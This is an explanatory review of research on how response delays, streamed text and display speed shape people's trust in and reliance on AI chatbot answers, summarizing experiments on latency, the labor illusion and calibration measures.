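# How response speed and fluency affect trust in AI answers

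## Trust, reliance and the cues people judge by

People who ask an AI system a question often can't check the answer. They may lack the expertise, time or sources, so they judge it partly by how long it took, whether it appeared gradually on the screen, how easily it reads and how confident it sounds. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to find out how much each of these features influences people's judgment and whether it is related to the answer's correctness.

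Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether a certain painkiller is safe for him. He has no medical training and the pharmacy is shut. The chatbot answers yes and gives three sentences of reasons. The full reply might appear immediately, appear after ten seconds of blank screen, or start after one second and continue at roughly his reading speed. The same text is equally likely to be right in each case, but experiments have found that differences of this kind can measurably change how people judge an answer.

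People usually do not openly question a chatbot's answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined two large collections of real chatbot conversations and found about 369,000 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled 28.7 percent of these replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. In the other 71 percent, the user went on without doing either, but did not necessarily believe the answer. Transcripts do not record what users thought or whether they looked something up elsewhere.

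### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, a distinction AI researchers still use. Trust is a person's attitude that a machine (or another person) will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behavior, in this case acting on an AI answer. Lee and See drew on the work of the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. Too little time, too much effort, a heavy workload, or a person's confidence in their own ability can therefore affect whether trust leads to reliance.

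Trust in an AI assistant is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so one can change without the other. Suppose a bookkeeper accepts eight in ten of an assistant's answers about tax rules. In the week before a filing deadline, she accepts nearly all of them because she has no time to look anything up. Her reliance has risen, although she trusts the assistant no more than before. Later she reads about a bad mistake it made for someone else. She now trusts it less but uses it just as much, because her firm pays for no other tool. Then the provider switches to a weaker model without telling her, and more of the answers she accepts are wrong. Accepting wrong AI answers is overreliance, so hers has risen even though her trust and habits haven't changed. Liking the assistant is also different from trusting it, since she may enjoy its friendly tone and still not believe its answers about depreciation.

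Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and what a system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Both have done damage. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers out of distrust and lost much of the benefit.

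Trust that matches a system's accuracy only on average is not enough. If a system is right 70 percent of the time and a user gives every answer a 70 percent chance of being right, the user still can't tell which answers to reject. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. For someone reading a series of chatbot answers, calibrated trust therefore has to mean trust that rises and falls with the chance that each answer is correct.

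### The lens model

The man with the painkiller cannot see whether the answer is correct, only features that may or may not go along with correctness. Psychologists have a standard model for this situation, the lens model. Fritz Heider had the idea around 1930, and his colleague Egon Brunswik developed it into a tool for experiments (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*). A person wants to know a fact they cannot observe directly, called the criterion, and infers it from observable features, called cues, much as one sees an object through a lens. Each cue has a validity, meaning how well it predicts the criterion, and a weight, meaning how strongly the person's judgment follows it. (The literature calls these "ecological validity" and "cue utilization".) The correlation between judgment and truth is called the person's achievement.

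In an early application in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement, measured as the correlation between estimates and scores, was 0.47. With an AI answer, the criterion is whether the answer is correct, and the judgment is how sure the reader feels. The cues are the pause, the gradual appearance of the text, the easy prose and the confident tone.

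The model also has a mathematical form, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) used in *Determinants of linear judgment* to pool 78 papers on 259 different judgment tasks. Researchers fit one equation that predicts the person's judgments from the cues and a second that predicts the truth from the same cues. If whatever the two equations miss is unrelated, then

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

where G is how closely the predictions of the two equations agree, Rₑ is how well the cues predict the truth at all, and Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights. Average achievement across the tasks was 0.55 and average G was 0.81, so people can be quite good at this. But G was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and an AI answer easily offers more than three. None of these tasks involved a chatbot. The term Rₑ matters most for what follows, because it sets a ceiling: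 where the cues hardly predict correctness, even a perfect judge of cues will do badly.

A cue distorts judgment when people give it more or less weight than its validity warrants. If a system's slow and fast answers are right equally often, readers who give speed any weight make a mistake. If its hedged answers are right half the time and its confident ones nine times in ten, readers who ignore the hedging miss useful information. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) applies the same reasoning to whole AI systems. In its account, how accurately users assess a system's trustworthiness depends on how valid the cues are and how users apply them.

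*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes testing this by changing the quality of the underlying model and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. Experiments can also keep the answers fixed and change only the cue, as in the three versions of the painkiller answer. If trust changes, the cue affects it. Participants' reliance on the cue may still be reasonable, since they may have learned it in a setting where it was valid. Cues also tend to occur together. If a system's long answers are usually also its confident ones, users will find it hard to learn whether length or confidence, if either, is associated with being right.

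### What the wait consists of

Latency, the time between a request and its answer, is hard to interpret as a cue because it has several unrelated causes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mind the Delay* (Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, stores intermediate results in memory and produces its first output token. It then adds one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and everything generated so far. An interface can therefore show the text as it is generated, which is called streaming, or wait until it is complete.

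With a streaming interface and a model that reasons out of sight before it answers, the arithmetic is roughly this:

- time to first token = queueing + prompt processing + hidden reasoning
- time to last token = time to first token + writing time

Engineers measure time to first token in different ways. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) counts only the scheduling delay and the processing of the prompt. In *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure up to the first *visible* token because commercial reasoning models hide their reasoning. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, reports a separate "time to first answer token" that includes the time spent reasoning. For trust, the relevant moment is when the person first sees part of the answer.

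Queueing delay depends on how busy the servers are. Patel and colleagues give the average delay as ρᵏ/(μ − α), under simplifying assumptions about how requests arrive and how long they take. Here α is the number of requests arriving per second, μ is the number the server can complete per second, ρ is α/μ, and k is the number of requests the server handles at once. Suppose a server can complete 10 requests a second and handles 25 at once (these figures are invented). Even if the question, model and answer are the same, the average queueing delay is 0.07 seconds at 9 arrivals a second and nearly 8 seconds at 9.9.

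The part of the wait caused by hidden reasoning, however, is related to the question. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size on mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to competition level. The reasoning models' running time rose strongly with difficulty, because harder problems led to longer chains of reasoning, while the ordinary models' running time changed much less.

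*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual targets for chat as 0.5 to 2 seconds to the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each token after it. At that pace, a 300-token answer takes 15 to 30 seconds to write. Even the slower rate, 10 tokens a second, is faster than typical reading speed, which *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* estimates at about 6 tokens a second. Some current systems write faster still. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second on its maximum setting, and at 2.46 seconds to the first answer token on its low-effort setting.

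A user who waits ten seconds at a blank screen can't tell whether the delay comes from a crowded server or a long chain of reasoning. Hammond called the region between causes and their visible effects a "zone of ambiguity" because one effect can have several causes, as this delay can.

### Measuring the effect of a cue

To test whether people's confidence in AI answers is justified, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, judging only by its text. They compared this human confidence with model confidence, the probability of being correct that they computed from the model's token probabilities. The calibration gap is human confidence minus model confidence. In an illustration from the paper, the reader's confidence in an answer is 0.95 and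 the model's is 0.46, so the gap is 0.49. In the experiments, they grouped answers by confidence and measured the difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers.

Researchers can also calculate the gap by subtracting the model's accuracy, instead of its confidence, from the reader's confidence. The choice matters because the two models that Steyvers and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions were overconfident. A reader whose confidence exactly matched such a model's would show no gap by the confidence measure but would still expect too many right answers.

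Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and neither version of the gap measures it. The common measure for confidence ratings is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' default explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are old by now, but the comparison shows that a system can contain information about correctness that doesn't reach its users.

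When people simply accept or reject, researchers turn to signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Applied to AI answers, the hit rate H is the share of correct answers that a person accepts. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts, which makes it a direct measure of overreliance. The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

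d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and is 0 when a person cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject answers, and is negative when a person leans toward accepting.

In a hypothetical example, one group of people judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in plain form, and a similar group judges the same 200 answers with an added cue, such as a more confident tone.

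| Invented data | Plain answers | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 31 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Right decisions overall | 138 of 200 | 134 of 200 |

The cue made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but they could tell the two apart exactly as well as before. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 69 to 84, which on its own would suggest that people's judgment had improved. The results for wrong answers alone would suggest that it had become much worse.

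d′ and c can be separated only if the impressions that correct and wrong answers make on people follow normal curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. The formulas also fail at rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite, and small studies can easily produce such rates. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed each participant four correct and four wrong answers, so anyone who rejected all four wrong ones would have had a false-alarm rate of zero. They report other measures, including "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. In the invented data, false trust rises from 31 to 37 percent (50 of 134), while the false-alarm rate rises from 31 to 50 percent.

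The harm from such a shift depends on how often the system is right. If the rates stay the same but 180 of the 200 answers are correct, the cue raises the number of right decisions from 138 to about 161, because most of the extra answers people accept are correct. People also accept ten wrong answers instead of six.

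## What a wait before the answer suggests to people

Users cannot see what causes a delay, so they guess. They may think the system is working hard on the question, is unsure, or has lost its connection. Each guess gives them a different reason to believe or doubt the answer.

For decades, researchers studying delays mostly wanted to know how long people would tolerate them. In 1968, Robert Miller proposed limits for various kinds of exchange with a computer and suggested that a pause of about four seconds could break the thread of a conversation. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, summarize the thresholds that later guidance settled on: a response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about 1 second keeps the user's flow of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. *Worth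 the Wait?* (2026) also cites a 1984 review by Ben Shneiderman, who found evidence that longer and more variable delays slow users down and frustrate them. In web search, users notice delays above roughly one second and prefer to click on the page that loads faster, even when the content is identical.

These thresholds help predict when a wait will annoy people, but a wait can annoy someone without making them doubt the answer. It can also make the answer seem better.

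### Effort, doubt or a fault

People often judge how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it. Kruger and colleagues called this the effort heuristic in 2004. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which Kruger and colleagues asked participants to judge two paintings by the same artist. Some heard that the first had taken 18 hours and the second 4, and others heard the reverse. Both groups gave the higher rating to the painting that had supposedly taken longer. If people treat answers the same way, a slow answer should seem more careful.

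Kupor and colleagues found in 2014, however, that people thought more highly of a decision when someone had thought about it at length only if the decision was difficult. For easy decisions, more thought generally lowered their opinion, though not always by a statistically significant amount. People seem to have a rough idea of how much thinking a question deserves.

A pause can also suggest doubt. In 1995 Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams played listeners recorded answers to factual questions. The longer a speaker had paused before answering, the less the listeners believed that the speaker knew the answer. Hesitation can also make a person look better. Critcher and colleagues asked participants about two people who each kept a wallet full of cash they had found. Participants judged the one who took longer to decide to be less dishonest, because the delay suggested inner conflict.

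A delay from a machine may also suggest that something has gone wrong. In a study by Tan and colleagues, one participant who waited 20 seconds for each answer to begin wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off".

Researchers who write about AI answers disagree about whether a wait raises or lowers people's trust. *Worth the Wait?* describes two schools. One, which includes the designers of the chatbot-comparison site compar:IA, expects people to take speed as a sign of competence. The other expects people to take time as a sign of care. In the terms of the lens model, both schools expect people to give the wait some weight, but they disagree about whether that weight is positive or negative.

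### Fast and slow forecasts

Efendić and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,928 participants on how people interpret the speed of a forecast. In the first two, participants imagined they were admissions officers predicting students' success or sales officers predicting product sales. For each of six students or products, they learned that a colleague, or an algorithm called StatCast, had made a prediction either "immediately" or "after a long pause". They then rated how accurate they thought the prediction was.

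Participants rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. The pattern was the same for how likely they said they would be to use a prediction as their own.

In the third study, 486 participants rated predictions on a seven-point scale. They gave a colleague's predictions an average of 4.85 when slow and 3.34 when fast. Speed made a much smaller difference for an algorithm's predictions, which averaged 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when fast. Most of the contrast therefore came from distrust of fast colleagues, although the paper's title is about distrust of slow algorithms.

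Efendić and colleagues also asked how difficult the task was and how much effort had gone into each prediction. About 81 percent of participants who judged colleagues called forecasting difficult for a human, and about 79 percent of those who judged the algorithm called it easy for an algorithm. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. It had two steps:

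- From speed to effort: slow predictions suggested more effort, whether they came from a colleague or from the algorithm.
- From effort to accuracy: participants who saw more effort in a colleague's prediction also rated it as more accurate, and this accounted for the whole benefit of slowness. For the algorithm, perceived effort had no relation to perceived accuracy.

This explains why the algorithm gained nothing by seeming to work hard, but not why slow predictions lowered its ratings. If people ignore effort when they judge an algorithm, they should rate its slow and fast predictions equally. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a "buggy" program, but they did not test this. Participants probably did not see slow human forecasters as mainly unsure, because they would then have preferred fast ones.

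The fourth study varied difficulty directly, in two experiments with 100 people each. The instructions described a prediction as easy when nine or ten valid pieces of information about the student or employee were available, and as very difficult when only one or two were. When predictions were difficult, participants in both experiments rated slow ones as more accurate. When predictions were easy, participants rated slow ones as less accurate in one experiment and saw no difference in the other.

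Efendić and colleagues conclude that once people know how difficult a task is, speed has a similar effect for humans and algorithms. Their data support this only in part. In both experiments, participants gave human colleagues more credit for slowness than they gave the algorithm, and the algorithm's speed had no significant effect overall. The groups were small enough that an effect as weak as the one in the third study could have gone undetected. The task was also difficult in an odd sense, because a forecaster who has only one fact about a student can't learn more by taking longer.

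In the first four studies, participants saw fast and slow predictions side by side. In the fifth, 236 people each rated 12 football predictions that were either all described as fast or all described as slow. The ratings combined accuracy and persuasiveness.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | First prediction | Last prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm described as fast | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Algorithm described as slow | 4.33 | 3.96 |

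Participants' opinion of the slow algorithm fell as they saw more of its predictions, while their opinion of the fast one held steady. A single slow answer may therefore matter less than a series of them. When Efendić and colleagues looked at only the first prediction each participant saw in the other studies, the algorithm's speed made no difference.

### From ratings to choices

The last two studies came closer to measuring reliance. In the sixth, 200 people rated how likely they would be to disregard the algorithm's prediction and consult a colleague instead. The average rating was 3.90 for slow predictions and 3.48 for fast ones. A separate group of 50, who were told nothing about speed, averaged 3.54, almost the same as for fast predictions. So slowness seems to have made people less willing to rely on the algorithm, but speed didn't make them more willing. Participants only stated their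 intentions, and nobody actually consulted a colleague.

In the seventh study, people made real choices with a little money at stake. Another 200 people saw 12 predictions for upcoming football matches, each with a response time of 0.9 to 2.9 seconds (fast) or 10.9 to 12.9 seconds (slow). They then chose three as their own and earned an extra £0.05 for each one that came true. Fast predictions received 63.5 percent of the 600 choices, compared with the half or so expected if speed had made no difference.

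British participants chose fast predictions 59.3 percent of the time and American participants 67.6 percent. The Americans knew less about the English second-tier league, and Efendić and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people rely more on speed when they know less about the subject. That would apply to someone who can't check an AI answer, although Britons and Americans may differ in other ways too.

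Efendić and colleagues did not find a penalty for slow algorithms in all their experiments. In a further study, reported only in the paper's supplementary material, they varied the forecaster's expertise. When the forecaster had average expertise, participants rated slow predictions as more accurate, even when they came from the algorithm. When the forecaster was an expert, speed had no effect, possibly because the ratings were already close to the top of the scale.

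Participants in all of these studies were told how fast a prediction was and never had to wait for one. The first six studies described the speed in words, and the seventh displayed it as a number. This method isolates what people infer from a delay, because reading about a delay doesn't bore or frustrate them. It also ensures that they notice the delay, whereas they might miss a real one.

### Waits that people sat through

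The results looked different when the speed of an algorithm's advice actually changed. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that a word processor should respond at once, but someone deciding about a prisoner's parole might benefit from slower advice. They tested slower advice on much simpler visual recognition tasks, in a series of experiments online and in person. Participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithm was slower.

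Unusually, reliance rose where it was justified and fell where it was not. This suggests better discrimination, at least between good and bad algorithms, whereas the cue in the invented example for d′ and c left discrimination unchanged. Whether participants also got better at spotting the occasional wrong answer from a good algorithm is a separate question.

Interviews with the in-person participants suggest why the delay helped. Park's (2020) thesis on the same experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that people often used the wait to think about the task, how they and the algorithm each arrived at an estimate, and how the two compared. On this account, the delay helped by giving people time to think, and they did not need to infer anything about the algorithm from it.

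In an incentivized laboratory experiment with 116 students, a longer response time from an AI system, compared with a short one, was also associated with lower algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. This was true both for tasks that called for fast, intuitive thinking and for tasks that called for slow, deliberate thinking. Lower aversion means more reliance, which is an improvement only if the advice is good.

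### A chatbot that starts after 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Unlike these experiments, Tan and colleagues' study used a system like today's chatbots, whose users write their own questions and read long answers. They assigned 240 American adults, all of whom used AI assistants at least once a month, to a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its answers began 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each request and then appeared at a fixed 25 tokens a second. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the system was "thinking". Each person completed three tasks. Some people created things, such as a slogan for a school app, and others worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend who wanted to leave a marketing job to become an artist. At the end, they rated the answers on seven scales from 1 to 7.

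| Wait to the first word | Participants | Noticed a delay | Rated thoughtfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 79 | 27% | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 80 | 66% | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 81 | 82% | 6.11 |

Participants who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers about a third of a point more thoughtful than those who waited 2 seconds. They rated usefulness higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 seconds (6.19), the only significant difference in usefulness between the waits. With seven scales, some differences are likely to appear by chance. After a correction for seven tests, the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) would roughly meet the threshold for significance, but the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not.

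The wait had no significant effect on agreement with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant". Average agreement in the six groups ranged from 5.80 to 6.19. Three of the four researchers work at the engineering school NYU Tandon, which published a press account of the study. *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* leaves this result out and warns that people "may place undue trust in slower systems". The experiment neither directly supports nor refutes that warning. Tan and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and the effect on thoughtfulness was smaller than that. An equally small effect on trust could have gone undetected, especially as the ratings were already high.

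Whether participants waited 2 seconds or 20 made no measurable difference to how many requests they sent or how often they copied and pasted. Copying is only a rough sign of reliance, since people can copy text to rewrite it. The tasks also had no correct answers, so the results could not show whether people relied on the chatbot too much.

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. About 45 percent said it had made little or no difference. About 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and one of them assumed the chatbot took longer because it was providing so much information. About 14 percent suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits and in the advice tasks. Another 14 percent said the wait was acceptable if the answer was good. Participants explained even the same 20-second delay in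 different ways, and nearly a fifth of those who had that delay did not report one.

Tan and colleagues removed 63 people whose median wait was more than 20 percent longer than intended, which could have distorted the comparison. An extra half second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group, while someone in the 20-second group could wait almost 4 extra seconds and stay in. If slow servers or connections caused the extra waiting, the rule should have excluded the most people from the 2-second group, and those who remained in it might have differed from those in the other groups.

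The researchers don't break down the 63 exclusions by condition. If the 303 people before this step had been split evenly, each group would have started with 101 and lost between 20 and 22, so the exclusions would have been balanced. But the researchers may have started with uneven groups, or replaced people in the groups that shrank most. In either case, the exclusions would have been uneven even though the final groups were similar in size.

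### Voice agents

People expect fast replies in spoken conversation. The gap between speakers' turns is usually less than a second, and silences of more than four seconds can suggest that communication has broken down. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) cite these findings in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* and test how they carry over to AI characters. In virtual reality, 54 people talked with nine characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model produced the replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person finished speaking.

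When nothing filled the silence, participants rated characters that answered after 6.5 seconds as less competent than those that answered after 1.5 seconds. They also felt less engaged and more uncomfortable with the slower characters, and were less willing to talk to them again. Afterwards, 33 of the 54 participants said the character they liked least was one that had answered after 6.5 seconds. The competence question was whether the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive", so some participants may have marked a slow character down for being less interactive without thinking it less reliable.

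Maslych and colleagues also tested ways to fill the delay. In some conversations, the character touched its chin or the back of its head and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". In others, a loading icon turned above its head while a processing sound played. The humanlike fillers made the 4-second and 6.5-second delays seem shorter but did not significantly raise competence ratings at either delay. The loading icon had no significant effect on any of the ratings. If participants had taken the pause as a sign of careful thought, having the character act out careful thought should have raised its competence ratings more than it did.

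### Delays by formula and messages that explain them

Some designers slow a chatbot down on purpose to make it seem more human. Gnewuch and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024), in *Explaining the Wait*, used in their own experiment. It first scores the complexity of each sentence by its length and the length of its words:

C = 0.39 × words + 11.8 × (syllables/words) − 15.59

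It then turns that score into a delay in seconds, for scores above zero:

D = 0.2 × ln(C + 0.5) + 0.5

The delays for all the sentences in a message are added together. One answer in the experiment explained what a supernova is. Its first sentence had 17 words and 23 syllables, which gives a complexity C of about 7 and a delay D of about 0.9 seconds. The full answer had four sentences and appeared after 3.9 seconds, including 0.3 seconds for transmission and processing. Because the formula uses a logarithm, making a sentence much more complex adds only a little delay, while each extra sentence usually adds at least half a second.

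Gnewuch and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a chatbot that waited in this way than with one that answered instantly, and found the conversation more natural. Other researchers have found delayed chatbots less likable. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the results conflict because users can't tell what a delay means, so they added a message to explain it. The instant chatbot told users it was searching its knowledge base for the best match, and the slower one told them it was using their question as a prompt for its "latest AI model". The researchers had actually prepared all the answers in advance.

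The analysis covered 194 people. Each watched a video of one version answering astronomy questions and then rated their trust in it.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | No message | With a message |
|---|---|---|
| Instant answer | 5.58 | 6.04 |
| Delay set by the formula | 5.91 | 5.81 |

The message raised trust in the instant chatbot and had no significant effect on trust in the slower one. Tan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a message shown during a pause increases trust, but trust increased only where there was hardly any pause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people have become used to chatbots taking a while to answer, so they now need an explanation for an instant answer rather than for a delay.

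Without a message, participants trusted the slower chatbot a little more than the instant one, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The two speeds may also have been too similar, as participants rated both as fairly fast.

An explanation for a delay can also be false. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an interface displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when a user's trust was low, although the system did no extra reasoning. The researchers hoped this would correct trust that had fallen too far.

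### Whether task difficulty explains the differences

Efendić and colleagues make the most developed attempt to reconcile these findings. They propose that people compare the time an answer took with the time they think it should have taken. A wait suggests useful work if the task seems hard for the system, but suggests that something is wrong if the task seems easy.

The account fits several results. Most people think forecasting is easy for an algorithm, and they rated slow forecasts lower. Helping someone write a tactful email to a friend may seem harder for a machine, and a wait made those answers seem more thoughtful. Checking in a hotel guest is a simple exchange, and slow voice agents seemed less competent. The length of the wait alone can't explain this pattern. The slow football forecasts took about as long as the 9-second answers that people rated most useful, and the voice agents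 seemed less competent after only 6.5 seconds.

But only Efendić and colleagues measured or varied perceived difficulty. For the other experiments, any claim about how hard the task seemed is a guess made after the results were known, and it is easy to make such a guess fit. A simpler explanation for the voice result is that a silence of several seconds is awkward in spoken conversation, however hard the question is. Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the wait differed between creation and advice, although they had expected that people might accept a long pause while a chatbot comes up with ideas and resent it when they only want a recommendation.

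Other results fit the account poorly. The 116 students were less averse to slow advice on both intuitive and deliberate tasks. But those labels describe how people think about a task, and a task that takes people no thought, such as recognizing what is in a picture, can be hard for a machine. The fourth study is a more direct problem for the account, because participants knew how difficult each prediction was and still treated colleagues and algorithms differently.

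The findings of Park and colleagues are the hardest to explain in this way. If visual recognition seems hard for an algorithm, slow advice should look better whether the algorithm is good or bad, and if it seems easy, slow advice should look worse in both cases. Neither assumption explains why a wait would lead people to follow good algorithms more and bad ones less. To explain that, a wait has to do more than send a signal, and the interviews suggest that it gives people time to work out their own answer. Someone who can't form their own view, like the man asking about his painkiller, would gain little from the extra time.

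People's expectations may also have changed between the earlier experiments and the later ones. In 2020 few people had used a system that took longer in order to reason more. Chatbot users now often choose between a quick mode and a slower one that is supposed to be more accurate, so they may have come to expect more from a slow answer. Nobody has repeated the forecasting studies with people who are used to such systems, so the difference between the results for a slow StatCast and a slow chatbot could come from the task, the kind of system, the year, or the chatbot's users actually having to wait.

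## Answers that unfold on screen and answers that appear at once

Most of the experiments on waiting changed the time before an answer began, or told people how long a forecast had taken. Chatbot users may also notice how quickly the rest of an answer follows the first word, and whether the text appears gradually or all at once.

An answer that takes 12 seconds to complete can reach the man asking about his painkiller in different ways. He may look at a blank screen for all 12 seconds and then see the whole text. Or the text may start after 1 second and unfold at about the pace he reads, or start after 10 seconds and appear rapidly over the last 2. The latency to the last word is the same in all three cases, so researchers who record only that number can't tell which difference affected him. Tan and colleagues changed only the wait for the first word. Other researchers have changed the pace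 or removed the unfolding.

### The labor illusion

Streaming is meant to let users start reading sooner. Research on older websites suggests it may also change what people think of the answer, because people tend to value a service more when they can watch it work.

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) asked 266 people to search for the same trip on a copy of a popular travel-booking site. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices, some immediately and others after 10 to 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. Others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and a growing list of the fares it appeared to find.

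People who watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, while people who saw only the bar rated it at 4.96. Buell and Norton call this increase in perceived value from visible work the labor illusion. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew, with or without the display.

The value score averaged four questions about whether the service was high quality, whether people would want to use it, how much they would pay, and whether others would approve of it. The score is closer to a measure of liking the service than of trusting its results, and participants had no basis for doubting the flights it showed.

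In a second experiment, 118 people used an instant site and a slow one and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 percent after 60 seconds.

Seeing the work seems to matter more than how much of it there is. In a third experiment, some people read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search and then watched a bare progress bar for 30 seconds. They guessed that it had searched 53 sites on average. People who watched the search itself guessed only 28, yet they rated the service higher (5.13 against 4.49). They also credited it with more effort and felt more grateful to the company, and Buell and Norton argue that this gratitude raises the rating.

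They then varied the real amount of work, and ratings did not differ significantly between a search of 3 sites and a search of 36. But the display clearly raised ratings when the service searched 36 sites (5.16 against 4.47) and not when it searched 3 (4.65 against 4.44). With only 116 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the display's effects at 3 and 36 sites.

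The illusion can also backfire. On a simulated dating site, everyone received a "perfect match" with a compatibility score of 96.4 percent, but the attractiveness of the photo varied. When the photo was unattractive, people who had watched the site search for 15 seconds rated the site 2.47, compared with 3.24 from people who got the same match instantly. People blame a service when they see a lot of effort produce a poor result. This offers little protection to someone who can't check an AI answer, because they can't blame the service for a poor result they don't recognize.

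*Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (2017) reports a later field study in food service, in which researchers let customers and kitchen staff see each other. Customers' ratings of quality rose by 22.2 percent, but service also became faster, so customers may have been responding partly to a real improvement.

### Text at three speeds, and scrambled

The work that chatbot users see is the answer being written. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, tested whether the way a text appears changes what people think of it. They asked 297 people to imagine they were writing a story or working for a tourist agency. Participants read the start of a text, clicked a button and watched an AI tool appear to continue it. The researchers had prepared the continuations in advance and randomly paired them with five display styles.

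College-educated adults read about 200 to 400 words a minute. The slow style ran at 160 words a minute, a little faster than most people type, and the medium style at 600, a little faster than most people read. The fast style, at 6,000, came close to showing the text all at once, since it would put 500 characters on the screen in less than a second. GPT-6 Astra's output speed works out at about 2,400 words a minute. The last two styles also ran at 600 words a minute, but in one the letters appeared from the end of the text backwards, and in the other they appeared in random order.

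| Average rating (−2 to 2) | Quality of the text | Seems human | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Random order | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Display style had a small effect on judged quality, with medium rated above both slow and fast, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted no difference. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that display style accounts for once other factors are set aside, was 0.02 for quality, 0.03 for trustworthiness and 0.07 for seeming human, but 0.19 for how comfortable the text was to read.

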